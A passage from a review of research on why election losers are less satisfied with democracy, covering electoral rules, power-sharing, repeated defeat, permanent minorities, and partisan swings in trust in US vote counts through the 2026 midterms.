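The regional estimates are also less certain than the number of respondents suggests. Only 17% of the European respondents lived under majoritarian rules, or about two of the 12 countries. If those two had unusually wide gaps for some other reason, proportional rules would appear to narrow the gap more than they do. The statistical model makes this problem worse because it lets average satisfaction differ between countries but assumes that the electoral system is the only national characteristic that changes the effect of losing. Gaps differ for other reasons too, so the estimated effect of electoral rules is less precise than the model indicates.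 The African and Latin American results are uncertain for the same reason, so they are better evidence that the European pattern is not universal than that proportional elections harm losers.

Dawson describes the design of electoral institutions as one of the most robust influences on the winner–loser gap, citing Farrer and Zingher among others. However, Farrer and Zingher's results support this only for Western Europe.

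### Mixed rules and strong legislatures

A comparison that assumes a steady change from majoritarian to proportional systems could miss an effect if people dislike the systems in between. According to van der Meer and Kern, Sofie Marien found that political trust in Europe in 2011 was higher in clearly proportional and clearly majoritarian systems than in those that blend the two. Blended systems may, for example, give bonus seats to the largest party, as Greece and Italy have done, or set a high threshold for entering parliament.

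Suppose average trust is 60 in majoritarian systems, 50 in mixed ones and 60 in proportional ones. A straight line through these values is flat, so a researcher relying on it would wrongly conclude that electoral systems make no difference to trust. This example concerns average trust, but Marien also tested the gap in political support between winners and losers and found that proportionality did not affect it.

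In presidential systems, losers may depend more on the legislature than on a coalition, because the president usually belongs to one party and stays in office for a fixed term. A strong congress can amend the president's budget or block a bill even when the opposition has no ministers. Dawson cites a 2021 study of presidential democracies by Yi-ting Wang for the finding that the gap tends to be smaller where power is more evenly divided between the executive and the legislature. Legislative strength protects losers in a different way from proportional representation, which can give an opposition party a fair share of the seats but does little for its voters if the president can ignore the legislature. A powerful legislature is also of little use to losers if the president's party controls it.

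The table summarizes the main tests since 2005. All of them measured satisfaction with democracy except Marien's, which concerned political trust.

| Study | Sample | Institution | Winner–loser gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marien (2011) | European countries | Proportionality | No effect |
| Bernauer and Vatter | 24 countries | Broad coalitions and direct democracy | Narrower: losers more satisfied, winners less |
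| Bernauer and Vatter | 24 countries | Electoral rules, party system, interest groups, executive–legislative balance | Winners less satisfied, losers no more satisfied |
| Han and Chang | 76 elections in 43 countries | District magnitude | About 1.5 points narrower in the most proportional system, not significant |
| Martini and Quaranta | 30 European countries | Lijphart's executives-parties dimension | Narrower between countries, no clear effect of changes over time |
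| Farrer and Zingher | Four world regions | Electoral system | Narrower in Europe and Asia, wider in Africa and Latin America |
| Wang (2021) | Presidential democracies | Legislative strength | Narrower where power is more evenly divided |

### Why the studies disagree

The number of countries limits all these tests more than the number of respondents does, as in the 1997 study. With one or two dozen countries, adding or dropping a few can change the result.

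Consensual institutions are also correlated with other national characteristics. Suppose that nine of ten proportional countries have low inequality and nine of ten majoritarian countries have high inequality. Only two of the 20 countries break the pattern, and researchers have to rely largely on those two to separate the effect of electoral rules from that of inequality. The same difficulty arises with wealth and the quality of government. Van der Meer and Kern note that the quality of government explains so much of the difference in satisfaction between countries that it tends to leave little for other factors to explain, while leaving it out can conceal weaker effects. Careful researchers can therefore reach different conclusions from the same surveys if they control for different things.

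The institutions in Lijphart's index tend to occur together. A researcher who tests several at once may therefore find that none is significant, even though they matter jointly, while one who tests only a single institution may attribute the others' effects to it. This could explain why broad indices give more consistent results than studies of particular institutions. But the index results are a poor guide to reform, because an average of ten indicators doesn't show which institutions a government should change.

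Survey timing probably explains more of the disagreement about average satisfaction, where studies using the CSES differ from the others, than of the disagreement about the gap. Bernauer and Vatter used the CSES, as did Han and Chang, yet they reached different conclusions about the gap. Han even found a narrower gap in more proportional systems in his first model, before adding inequality, so post-election interviews do not always hide the institutional effect. Nemčok and Wass found stability through the electoral cycle in *As time goes by the same sentiments apply*, which is another reason to doubt that timing matters much here.

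How studies define winning probably matters more. Voters for junior coalition partners seem to gain little from their party's entry into government, and proportional systems have many more of these voters. Counting them all as winners lowers the winners' average satisfaction mainly in proportional systems, so the gap there looks narrower even if losers are no more satisfied. Studies also differ in how many people they leave out. Half of Farrer and Zingher's respondents in Latin America were put in a separate category because they did not vote or did not know which party they supported, compared with 30% in Europe. The Latin American gap therefore describes a smaller and probably more politically engaged part of the public.

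Farrer and Zingher's European data date from 1982 to 1994, while their data from the other regions date from 2001 to 2011, so some of the difference between regions may reflect change over time. Dawson warns that a study's period matters because the size of the gap has varied. In his data, the average gap almost doubled between 1995 and 2024, although few countries changed their electoral systems substantially. Proportional rules may affect how a country's gap compares with its neighbors', but they cannot account for much of that growth.

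### New Zealand's change of electoral system

A country that changes its electoral system offers a better comparison, because its history and culture stay much the same. Such changes are rare, but New Zealand replaced its majoritarian system with a proportional one in the 1990s. Banducci, Donovan and Karp compared voters' attitudes in 1993, before the reform, with those in 1996, after it. According to van der Meer and Kern, voters had come to see the political system as more responsive to them, but trust in government had not risen in the same way.

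This is the closest thing in the literature to a before-and-after test, and it supports part of the case for proportional elections, because people who feel that politicians listen to them have less reason to resent a defeat. But New Zealanders had chosen the new system in a 1993 referendum, so some may have felt heard because they got the reform they had voted for. With only one survey before the change and one after, researchers also cannot separate the effects of the reform from those of other events in those three years.

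The comparison says little about the winner–loser gap, because both groups could have become more positive by the same amount. Measuring the reform's effect on the gap would take a second subtraction:

effect of the reform = (gap after − gap before) in New Zealand − (gap after − gap before) in similar countries without a reform

Suppose, with invented numbers, that New Zealand's gap had fallen from 0.15 to 0.10 while the gap in similar countries had risen from 0.12 to 0.14. The estimated effect of the reform would be −0.05 − 0.02 = −0.07. Because gaps vary from one election to the next, researchers would need several elections before and after the reform. They would also have to decide how to count voters whose party gained seats under the new rules but stayed out of office.

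New Zealand's later experience suggests that proportional representation has a limited effect on the gap. In 2017, the National Party won seats in proportion to its votes, but its voters still reacted strongly to losing office.

A second reform took place in Lesotho, where Cho and Bratton found in 2006 that losers were less dissatisfied with democracy after the country moved to a more proportional system. Farrer and Zingher cite this result, but it is in tension with their own conclusion that proportional rules help losers only after about four decades of stable democracy. Lesotho may be an exception, or people may respond differently to a reform they have lived through than to rules they have always had. Comparisons between countries, which make up nearly all the evidence, cannot detect the effect of living through a reform.

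### Seats, cabinets and vetoes

Allocating seats proportionally probably narrows the gap a little in long-established democracies, but the evidence does not support an effect near Lijphart's 16 points. The European results depend on very few majoritarian countries, and in the largest CSES comparison the effect was small and not significant once the analysis included inequality. Seats can still matter a great deal to a party's own voters, as Blais, Morin-Chassé and Singh found, but the usual winner–loser gap does not show this.

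There is better evidence that shared government narrows the gap, from Bernauer and Vatter and from Martini and Quaranta's comparison between countries. However, part of the narrowing comes from winners being less pleased with what they have won. Within countries, changes in power-sharing had no clear effect on the gap, and in the 2024 German survey the number of parties in a hypothetical coalition hardly affected whether people found the result acceptable. If a country began forming broader coalitions, winners would therefore probably become somewhat less satisfied, but it is unclear whether losers would become more satisfied.

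The evidence on veto powers is the thinnest, resting mainly on Anderson and colleagues' 2005 findings about federalism and veto players and on Wang's results for legislatures. Direct democracy can also work as a veto where citizens may call a vote on a law parliament has passed, which lets the losing side fight the government's program between elections. Van der Meer and Kern warn that the effects of consensual institutions on the gap, including those of federalism and veto powers, tend not to hold up when researchers examine each institution separately. Vetoes are a plausible protection for losers, but few researchers have so far tested them separately from the institutions that usually accompany them.

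## Repeated defeat, permanent minorities and new democracies

Seats, cabinet posts and vetoes give losers some influence until the next election. People whose party has a good chance of winning next time can manage without it for a few years, but it matters more to people whose party keeps losing, and most to members of an ethnic or regional minority that the majority can always outvote. In a new democracy, even supporters of a large party may doubt that they will get another fair chance to win.

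### When waiting is worth more than revolt

The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that losers accept a result when the chance to compete again is worth more to them than trying to overturn it by force. On this account, democracy can survive even among parties that care little for it.

Let W be what a group gets from a term in which its side governs, and L what it gets from a term in which its side is out of office. The group has just lost, and p is its chance of winning each later election. It gets L now and, on average, pW + (1 − p)L in every later term. People value later benefits less than immediate ones, so the model multiplies the next term's benefit by a discount factor d, which is between 0 and 1, the following term's by d², and so on. Since d + d² + d³ + … equals d ÷ (1 − d), the total is:

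value of accepting defeat = L + d × [pW + (1 − p)L] ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose W is 1, L is 0 and d is 0.8, so d ÷ (1 − d) is 4. Suppose also that revolt is worth 0.5, after allowing for its costs and the risk that it fails.

| Invented case | p | L | Value of accepting defeat | Better than revolt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Rare victories | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | No |
| Rare victories, but losers have some influence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.78 | Yes |
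| No victories, but losers have some influence | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Yes |

The third value is 0.3 + 4 × (0.1 + 0.27) = 1.78, almost as high as the value of an even contest, although the group still wins only one election in ten. A share of power can therefore substitute for alternation in office. Even if sharing power reduced W to 0.7, accepting defeat would still be worth 1.66. With no influence, the group would need at least a one-in-eight chance of winning each election to prefer waiting.

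The formula depends on strong assumptions. It treats p, W and L as fixed, although a government can redraw districts or take over broadcasters to reduce the opposition's chances. It also treats the losers as a single group that knows its chances and agrees on what a revolt would achieve, and assumes that the winners will leave office when they lose.

The model explains compliance better than consent. A small minority may stay peaceful only because the army would crush a revolt. If revolt is worth −1, accepting defeat is the better choice even when p and L are both zero. Such a group obeys the government without recognizing its right to govern, and its members might well report deep dissatisfaction in a survey.

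### What a second defeat adds

Voters don't know p, so they have to estimate it, partly from past results. A narrow defeat may not lower their estimate, but several defeats in a row should. People who have lost repeatedly should then be less satisfied with democracy than people who have lost once.

In their 2005 book, Anderson and his coauthors found that a second consecutive defeat disappointed voters further, and that trust in politics fell only after that second loss. But they compared surveys of different people over several decades, so they had to assume that voters stayed with the same party. If a losing party's more contented supporters left after the first defeat, those who remained would look more dissatisfied as a group even if no individual had become less satisfied.

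Chu, Chang and Wu (2014), in *Consenting to Lose or Expecting to Win*, instead used people's recollections of how they had voted in two elections. Those who had lost both were less satisfied than those who had lost only one. It made no difference whether the single defeat came first or second, whereas another study of CSES surveys concluded that the latest election matters more. Both studies depend on respondents correctly remembering a vote cast up to six years earlier.

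Dissatisfaction may also cause repeated defeat. Loveless describes a cycle in which discontented voters turn to radical parties, which are less likely to govern, so the same voters lose again. Researchers who interview each person only once cannot rule this out.

Ann-Kristin Kölln and Anna Kern avoided some of these problems by following the same Dutch voters from 2007 to 2012, through the elections of 2010 and 2012. The University of Gothenburg's *Repeated electoral defeats have negative effects on political trust* reports that trust in democratic institutions fell by up to 7.1% among people who lost twice in a row, compared with people who lost once. Satisfaction with democracy did not differ between the two groups.

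The comparison group is important here. Some people who lost once had won the first election and lost the second, while others had lost the first and won the second. Kölln and Kern compared repeated losers with each group in two pairs of elections. They also defined losing in two ways, as voting for a party that stayed out of government and as voting for a party whose share of the vote fell. That gave four tests for each attitude:

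| Repeated losers compared with people who … | Satisfaction with democracy | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|
| won, then lost | No difference in four tests | No difference in two tests, higher among repeated losers in two |
| lost, then won | No difference in four tests | Lower among repeated losers in four tests |

The headline figure comes from the second row, which compares people who had just lost with people who had just won, so it may show only the ordinary effect of winning. The first row is a better test of whether defeats accumulate, because everyone in it had just lost and they differed only in their earlier election results. An earlier defeat did not add to the new one's negative effect on satisfaction in any test.

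Repeated losers show higher trust in the first row because the group that won and then lost included voters for Geert Wilders's Freedom Party, who already had unusually little trust in institutions. Without those voters, repeated losers trusted institutions less than the other group under the vote-share definition, and about as much under the definition based on government. The evidence that the effects of defeat accumulate is therefore slight, and it depends on how researchers define losing and which voters they include.

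The 7.1% figure is also the least reliable of the four estimates in the second row. Trust was already changing differently in the two groups before the election, so Kölln and Kern do not interpret the 7.1% as an effect of losing. The other three estimates range from 2.1% to 4.5%.

One proposed explanation for the difference between satisfaction and trust is that people base their satisfaction on how democracy has worked so far, while their trust also reflects expectations about the future. That would fit Przeworski's model, in which losers care about their future chances. Another possibility is that losers simply distrusted the people who had just taken office, since the trust questions covered the government, parliament, politicians and parties.

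Kölln and Kern chose the Netherlands as a difficult test because they expected its power-sharing institutions to soften repeated defeat. Losing twice may therefore have larger effects in a majoritarian system. Losing two elections is also a much shorter experience than spending decades in opposition.

### Three losses in one survey

An experiment can assign defeats at random, so that repeated losers don't start out more discontented than other people. In early 2019, Kern, Marien and Muradova, in *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, asked 2,146 people in Ireland to vote in three mock referendums, on the waiting period for divorce, the voting age, and a constitutional article about women's life within the home. The researchers told participants that several thousand citizens were taking part. After each vote, they randomly assigned each person a result and told them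 whether the majority had agreed with them.

With each loss, participants grew more frustrated, became less willing to accept the decision, and saw the procedure as less legitimate. Three losses also made them see the whole political system as less legitimate. Losing had a stronger emotional effect than winning.

Kern and her coauthors argue that people blame the procedure to protect their self-esteem. In their account, people can attribute one or two defeats to bad luck, but after a third they look for someone else to blame. Consistent with this, participants' ratings of the procedure's fairness appeared to account for part of the effect.

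Suspicion can also be a reasonable inference. Suppose that someone sees a 5% chance that a vote is rigged so that they always lose, and expects to win half the time if it is fair. Three straight losses would then happen by chance one time in eight:

chance of rigging after three losses = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.125) = 0.30

A single loss would raise the suspicion only to about 10%. Participants who voted against lowering the voting age to 16 and then heard that most others had supported it had further reason for doubt, because a December 2017 poll had found that only 16% of Irish respondents favored the change.

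The experiment is the best evidence that the effects of defeat can accumulate. But participants lost three mock votes within a single survey, while losers of real elections have years to recover or become angrier, so the effect could be smaller or larger for them.

### Who gets a turn in government

Losers' chances of governing depend on both how many votes their party wins and how governments change. Otjes, Willumsen and Ligthart distinguish two patterns of change in *Complete Conquerors. Government Alternation and Satisfaction with Democracy*, a conference paper that preceded their article *Government alternation and satisfaction with democracy* (2025). In wholesale alternation, the opposition takes over when the governing parties lose their majority. In partial alternation, some parties leave and others enter, but at least one stays in office.

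Otjes and his coauthors suggest that research on electoral systems may have overlooked this difference. Where alternation is wholesale, the election decides who governs even under proportional rules, so voters may get both broad representation and a clear choice of government.

Partial alternation can also exclude some voters from government permanently. Suppose a center party always governs, alternating between a partner on the left and one on the right. The center party's voters never lose, and the partners' voters win about half the time. A fourth party that no other party will govern with never enters government, however often the coalition changes. Its voters may have a fair share of the seats but still see no prospect of power.

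Van der Meer and Kern note that governments in consensual systems are less likely to change completely. A higher L can therefore come with a lower chance of a clear victory, and voters will differ in which matters more to them.

Some evidence suggests that access to government affects how satisfied people are with democracy between elections. Nemčok and Wass found in *As time goes by the same sentiments apply* that satisfaction was stable through the electoral cycle, except in countries where alternation in government was frequent, partial and open to all parties. This may be because voters in those countries have more reason to revise their expectations before the next election.

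Parties that others once avoided sometimes enter government. Across 22 European countries, voters for populist parties have been less satisfied with democracy than voters for mainstream parties, but the difference narrowed as populist parties gained seats in parliament and entered cabinets. This is consistent with exclusion having contributed to their discontent. But a party that enters government may also attract more contented voters, which would narrow the difference without anyone becoming more satisfied.

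### Whether losers have to learn to lose

A good chance of winning the next election is worth little if the government may cancel or rig it. If each election takes place fairly with probability q, and losers get nothing from then on when one does not, the discount factor in the model becomes d × q. In the even contest from the earlier table, a q of 0.6 lowers the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.48, and the value of accepting defeat falls from 2 to 0.46. Revolt is now slightly better than accepting defeat, although the losing party is as popular as before.

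Losers in new democracies have a reason to react more strongly to defeat, since they have seen few governments leave office after losing. Anderson and colleagues compared old democracies with post-Communist countries and found lower satisfaction and larger winner–loser gaps in the newer group. They concluded that losers there "have not yet learned to lose." On this view, people learn from each peaceful change of government that defeat is temporary.

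Some of the weak support for democracy in these countries may also reflect opposition to the new regime rather than inexperience with defeat. Voters for the formerly ruling Communist parties supported the democratic system less than other voters did. Besides losing an election, they had lost a system in which their side was certain to win. Yet they had at least as much confidence in parliament as other voters. Anderson and his coauthors suggest that the Communist parties could use parliament to continue their fight. If so, having seats there reassured even voters who disliked the democratic system.

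Later European data show how hard it is to isolate the effect of experience. Loveless found that people in post-Communist countries were less satisfied than other Europeans by 0.54 points on a scale from 0 to 10, after he controlled for respondents' view of the economy, the quality of government and other factors. When he also included inequality, inflation and unemployment, the difference fell to 0.30 points and was no longer statistically significant. The number of years a country had been democratic had no clear effect in his main model. These estimates are for all respondents' satisfaction, not for the gap between winners and losers. Loveless links higher satisfaction in established democracies to their longer record of peaceful transfers of power, citing Moehler and Lindberg's 2009 research on Africa among other work.

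The winner–loser gap is not consistently wider in newer democracies. In the regional surveys that Farrer and Zingher used, Africa and Latin America had wider gaps than Europe only under proportional rules. Long experience with democracy does not keep the gap narrow either, as the growing dissatisfaction of British losers shows.

Individual countries also show that people do not learn to accept defeat steadily. Farrer and Zingher cite a study by Rose that found little evidence of a winner–loser gap in Turkey after its 2007 election. In Kenya, the 2002 election looked like a democratic breakthrough, but severe violence followed the disputed election of 2007. The two sides ended the crisis in 2008 by agreeing to share government, with the opposition candidate, Raila Odinga, as prime minister. In the model's terms, the agreement raised the payoff from losing (L) when many opposition supporters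 had stopped believing that elections gave them a fair chance of winning (p).

### Minorities that cannot win

A party that keeps losing can change its leader or its program, and its voters can switch to another party. Members of an ethnic or regional minority have fewer options. If everyone votes along ethnic lines, no campaign can win them a majority, and further elections only repeat the result.

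The average rate of winning does not show whether the same people keep losing. Suppose a country holds ten votes and 60% of the people are on the winning side each time. If each person has a 60% chance of winning each vote, regardless of earlier votes, only about one person in 10,000 will lose all ten. If the same 60% win every time, 40% of the people will lose all ten. The average person wins six votes out of ten in both cases.

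The legal scholar Lani Guinier argued in 1995 that a minority facing complete and consistent defeat lacks an incentive to respect the majority's laws. Lijphart likewise thought that continually denying a group access to power would erode its support for the political system. Farrer and Zingher expect such groups to try to leave the system, for example by seeking independence. Unlike the suspicious participants in the Irish experiment, a permanent minority objects to letting the majority decide everything. People who know they are outnumbered have no reason to take defeat as a sign of fraud, since they would also lose a fair count.

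There is little direct evidence on how permanent defeat affects satisfaction. Repeated losers in the Dutch panel had lost only two elections, and many could have chosen another party. Kern and colleagues state that their experiment does not capture systematic exclusion from power, because many things besides losing votes shape how disadvantaged groups see the political system. For example, if police or employers discriminate against a minority, its members may be dissatisfied for reasons that a change of government would not fix. A gap in satisfaction between minority and majority voters would therefore not be enough to show that permanent defeat caused it.

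In Northern Ireland, the Ulster Unionist Party, supported mainly by Protestants, governed from 1921 until 1972, when the British government suspended the regional parliament during a violent conflict. The Catholic minority had almost no prospect of entering government through elections. Many Catholics also faced discrimination in housing and employment, so the conflict cannot be attributed to electoral defeat alone. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 addressed the exclusion from government by requiring unionists and Irish nationalists to govern together.

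A permanent minority can still take part in government. The Swedish People's Party of Finland wins about 5% of the vote, mostly from Swedish speakers, yet it belonged to every government from 1979 to 2015, so by the usual rule its voters were winners throughout. Larger parties accepted it partly because it could work with either the left or the right. A minority party that wants independence may find no such partners. Without them, the minority has to rely on protections that do not depend on the majority's goodwill, such as a guaranteed share of power or control over its own schools and local government.

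## Whether losers trust the vote count

Most losers, unlike a permanent minority, cannot be sure they are outnumbered, so they have to trust the official count. If they think officials miscounted the votes, they have a democratic reason to reject the result, because they believe the majority did not choose the winners.

Belief in an accurate count is closer to losers' consent than satisfaction with democracy is, because dissatisfied voters can still agree that the other side won unless they think the count was false. After the 2020 American presidential election, 34% of Donald Trump's voters said they would accept Joe Biden as a legitimate president, according to the Voter Study Group, a polling project. It also found that 35% of Trump's voters were not at all confident in the tally of their own vote, compared with 8% of Hillary Clinton's voters after her defeat in 2016. *Perceptions of Electoral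 Integrity and Election-Related (Non-)Compliance* (Schnaudt 2024) uses German survey data to study whether people who suspect manipulation still obey a newly elected government.

Trusting the count differs from consenting to the result. A voter can accept the figures but think that money or hostile news coverage decided the election, and someone who suspects fraud may still obey every new law.

### One's own vote, the local count and the national count

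People's reported confidence in the vote count depends on which votes they are asked about. *Partisanship and Voter Confidence, 2000–2012* (Sances and Stewart 2014), the working version of their 2015 article, uses about 30 national surveys from the United States. In some, people rated their confidence in the counting of their own vote, and in others, the counting of votes across the country. The share giving the most confident answer was generally about 30 percentage points higher for people's own vote.

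Election results also affect people's confidence in the national count more than their confidence in the count of their own vote. Sances and Stewart compared polls from the year before and the year after four elections between 2004 and 2012. Confidence that their own vote was counted properly rose by about 20 points among people who had backed the winner and fell by about 2 points among those who had backed the loser, a relative shift of 22 points. For the national count, the relative shift was 32 points. Sances and Stewart suggest that people rely more on party loyalty when they know little about how a public service works, and voters have seen their own polling place but not the thousands of others.

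Voters' confidence in the count also depends on who won their state. Sances and Stewart used a 2012 survey of 200 voters in each state to test whether confidence jumped where Barack Obama's share of the state's vote passed 50%. At that threshold, the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in their state's count jumped by 28 points. The difference jumped by 13 points for confidence in the counting of their own vote and did not jump for the country's count.

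A year after Trump's defeat, Republicans and Trump voters had far more confidence in how the 2020 election was run locally than nationally. In the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *Nov 2021 Election Integrity Survey* (2021), 75% thought officials had run it well in their community, 61% in their state and 32% nationally. The state figure was lower in Georgia (52%), Arizona (46%) and Pennsylvania (40%). The center links these lower figures to strong messages denying the result in those states. But Trump had narrowly lost all three, and losing a state could lower confidence even without such messages.

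Sances and Stewart recommend judging election procedures by whether people trust that their own vote was counted correctly, because party loyalty affects this less than it affects trust in the national count. Trust in the national count is more relevant to studying losers' consent, since that count determines who governs.

### The same people before and after the result

Daniller and Mutz (2019), in *The Dynamics of Electoral Integrity*, followed the same Americans through the presidential elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. They classified voters by the candidate they preferred before the election, so anyone who switched to the winner afterward still counted as a loser. Their index of electoral integrity, from 0 to 1, covers much more than the vote count. It averages answers about whether elections are fair, whether they make the government listen, and whether the best candidates win or just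 those with the most money.

Winners' average rose by 0.18 in 2008, 0.05 in 2012 and 0.23 in 2016. Losers' average fell by 0.03, 0.09 and 0.07. Losing had the larger effect only in 2012, although Daniller and Mutz had expected it to matter more than winning.

Many of the losers in 2012 had also lost in 2008, and for them the first defeat lowered the index by 0.03 and the second by 0.10. This is stronger evidence than the Dutch panel provided that the effects of defeat accumulate, but it comes from a single pair of elections, both won by Obama. Something else unusual about 2012 could have produced the same pattern.

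The losers of 2012 also stayed distrustful. Their average trust fell from 0.49 before that election to 0.40 after it, and to 0.36 by October 2016. The winners of 2008 had lost about two-thirds of their gain in trust by the next election.

Trump claimed for much of the 2016 campaign that the election would be rigged, and then won it. Sinclair, Smith and Tucker (2018), in *It's Largely a Rigged System*, used a panel to see whether his supporters' confidence in the vote count changed with his claims or with the result. In October 2016, his voters were about as confident as they had been two years earlier, while Clinton's voters had become more confident. After the election, Trump voters' confidence rose and Clinton voters' confidence fell by similar amounts.

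Sinclair and colleagues predicted a rise in confidence of about three-quarters of a point, on a scale from 1 to 4, for Trump voters with only a high school education, and no clear change for those with postgraduate education. Among Clinton voters, strong Democrats lost the most confidence. The gap between the two sides lasted into the new administration.

Levy's study of the same election also found that Trump supporters gained confidence, but it found no change among Clinton's voters. Winners' gains are thus more consistent across studies than losers' reactions.

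### Two opposite swings, in 2020 and 2024

In 2020, losers' trust fell about as much as winners' trust rose. Surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, found that confidence in the national count fell from 56% to 28% among Trump's supporters and rose from 61% to 88% among his opponents. Stewart notes in *Trust in Elections* that Americans were more confident overall than after the 2016 election, but also more polarized. In *Donald Trump and the Lie*, Arceneaux and Truex conclude from polls taken on 40 days between October 2020 and January 2021 that belief in a stolen election was widespread and persistent.

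In *Explaining Partisan Gaps in Satisfaction with Democracy after Contentious Elections*, Whitt, Yanus and colleagues tested whether this distrust explains the gap in satisfaction. They interviewed 504 Americans in the week before the 2020 election and again between November 10 and 23. Satisfaction with democracy rose from 55% to 67% among Democrats and fell from 66% to 57% among Republicans.

The researchers then added changes in people's other answers to the regression to see which accounted for this split. Changes in economic expectations and negative emotions explained little of it. Changes in satisfaction with elections and the news media, and in the belief that American elections are free and fair, explained all of it, with elections mattering more than the media.

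That is consistent with suspicion about the election making losers dissatisfied with democracy. But people answered these similar questions in the same interview, and disappointed Republicans may have given lower ratings to all of them. Whitt and colleagues treat their causal conclusions as exploratory.

Four years later, the parties' positions reversed. Clinton (2025), in *Contingent Confidence*, combined a panel of 6,000 registered voters with about 48,000 other interviews, conducted almost daily from mid-October to mid-December 2024. Respondents rated how likely it was that "the votes were counted accurately" nationwide. Republican confidence rose by 31 points as soon as the networks projected Trump's victory, and Democratic confidence fell by 12. By mid-December, the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

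In the panel, 37.5% of Republicans became confident in the vote count after the election, and 17.5% of Democrats stopped being confident. The most affectively polarized people in both parties were the most likely to change their minds. The election result seems to be the only plausible reason Republicans changed their opinion of the count overnight, since the procedures were the same as the day before.

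The Cooperative Election Study, which followed 6,175 American adults, found a similar swing in agreement that elections are conducted fairly. *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* (Good Authority, 2025) reports that agreement rose from 28% to 55% among Trump's supporters and fell from 82% to 74% among Kamala Harris's. Even after Trump had won, only 11% of his supporters strongly agreed.

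### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won back both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. The University of California San Diego polled Americans nationally before and after the vote on whether the midterms would be, or had been, "free and fair". The results, published on November 20, appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms ‘free and fair’* (2026). Agreement rose from 55% to 93% among Democrats and from 43% to 66% among independents, but fell from 55% to 46% among Republicans.

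A 9-point drop is small, but Republican trust had been declining since soon after Trump's victory in 2024. Texas Public Radio's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reports that more than 80% of Republicans had confidence in the count after that election, and only 52% did after the midterms. A panel that began in October 2026 would miss most of that decline. Even so, 52% is far above the 22% that a similar poll found among Republicans after the 2020 election.

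Different questions produced quite different levels of trust. In October, about six in ten Americans were confident that the midterms would be fair and accurate, according to ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026), while only 49% expected them to be "free and fair" in the San Diego poll. Pew Research Center's *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026) used several questions in one survey of people who had voted, conducted from November 9 to 15:

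| Very or somewhat positive about … | Democratic voters | Republican voters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| the count of their own vote | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| the count of votes cast in person nationwide | 97% | 76% | 21 |
| how officials ran elections nationwide | 97% | 63% | 34 |
| the count of mail ballots nationwide | 94% | 44% | 50 |

Losing in 2026 cannot explain much of the 50-point gap over mail ballots. Only 41% of Republican voters trusted the count of mail ballots after the 2022 midterms, even though their party won the House. Trump's warnings about mail voting are a more likely explanation. *The Confidence Earthquake* (2021) predicted that, because of his focus on mail voting, the parties would be divided over mail ballots in 2020 but not in earlier elections.

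Across these elections, winners have usually gained more trust than losers have lost:

| Election | Source | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Daniller and Mutz | +18 | −3 |
| 2012 | Daniller and Mutz | +5 | −9 |
| 2016 | Daniller and Mutz | +23 | −7 |
| 2020 | Bright Line Watch | +27 | −28 |
| 2024 | Clinton | +31 | −12 |
| 2024 | Good Authority | +27 | −8 |
| 2026 | Los Angeles Times | +38 | −9 |

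The first three rows show changes in the average score on a 0–100 index, and the others show changes in the percentage of people who trust the election, so only the signs and rough proportions are comparable. Some elections have no such effect. Neither side's trust changed much in 2022, and Election Updates' *Voter Confidence in the 2018 Election* found no special rise among supporters of the winning party that year.

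### Fraud claims, corrections and concessions

Losing voters hear about an election partly from their own leaders, who can say they lost fairly or that the other side cheated. Researchers who survey voters after a real election cannot easily separate the effect of what leaders say from the effect of the result. Clinton therefore treats the 2024 changes as the combined effect of both.

In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2021), Berlinski and colleagues found that exposure to such claims lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. The claims did not lower support for democracy itself, though another experiment found that fraud claims also weakened belief in democratic government. Good Authority's *Allegations of fraud weakened voter confidence in the 2016 election* describes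 a study in which participants read a mock news story. In one version, an expert said that the election would be secure. In the others, the expert said that Democrats or Russians were trying to rig it.

Trump's accusations in 2016 nevertheless did not change his own voters' average confidence before the election. In a real campaign, unlike in an experiment, voters also hear rebuttals, and they may already have heard the accusations many times.

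Corrections seem to do little to restore trust in the vote count. Berlinski and colleagues showed some participants corrective messages from mainstream sources and found no measurable benefit. By November 2021, there had been audits in nearly every closely contested state and more than 80 judges had heard challenges to the 2020 result, yet many Republican and Trump voters still believed that fraud had been widespread. The audits may still have persuaded some voters, since nobody knows how many would have believed this without them.

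Reforms meant to improve elections can make voters less confident in the count. After the disputed election of 2000, Congress paid for new voting machines across the country. Sances and Stewart found that in 2008, voters in counties that had switched from electronic machines to paper were about 12 points less confident in the count of their own vote than voters in counties that had used paper throughout. Voters in counties that had switched to electronic machines were about 4 points less confident. By 2012, neither difference was statistically significant, so the unease may have faded.

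The evidence that concession speeches increase trust in the result comes mainly from comparing elections. Harris conceded promptly in 2024, and about twice as many Democrats trusted the result as Republicans had after 2020, when Trump refused to concede. But Democratic leaders had also defended the electoral process throughout the campaign, so the speech was not the only difference. A study by Clinton found that Democratic local officials, many of whom had run for office themselves, did not lose confidence. Before the vote, Republicans who administered elections were almost 30 points more confident than other local Republican officials, so they might be able to persuade doubtful voters in their party.

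On election night in 2026, Trump told an interviewer that he would accept the results, but a few days later he questioned whether the election had been honest. Lauren Prather, a director of the San Diego center, thinks the fall in Republican trust may have been smaller because Trump and losing Republican candidates conceded early and because trust was already low. Researchers could measure the effect of a concession by showing it to a random half of the losing side's voters soon after the result.

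### When distrust has a reason

Losers are sometimes right to suspect the count. A survey that just records distrust cannot distinguish a voter who saw officials stuff a ballot box from one who is only disappointed, so researchers need independent evidence about how well officials ran the election. In *Measuring Electoral Integrity around the World*, Martínez i Coma describes a data set built for this purpose. Election experts rate each national election on 49 indicators covering the 11 stages of the electoral cycle, and the ratings produce a score out of 100.

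Suppose losers' trust falls by 10 points after elections that experts rate as clean and by 30 points after elections with serious fraud. Losing may then explain about 10 of the 30 points, and the fraud the other 20. This split is approximate, because leaders probably complain more loudly when they have real evidence.

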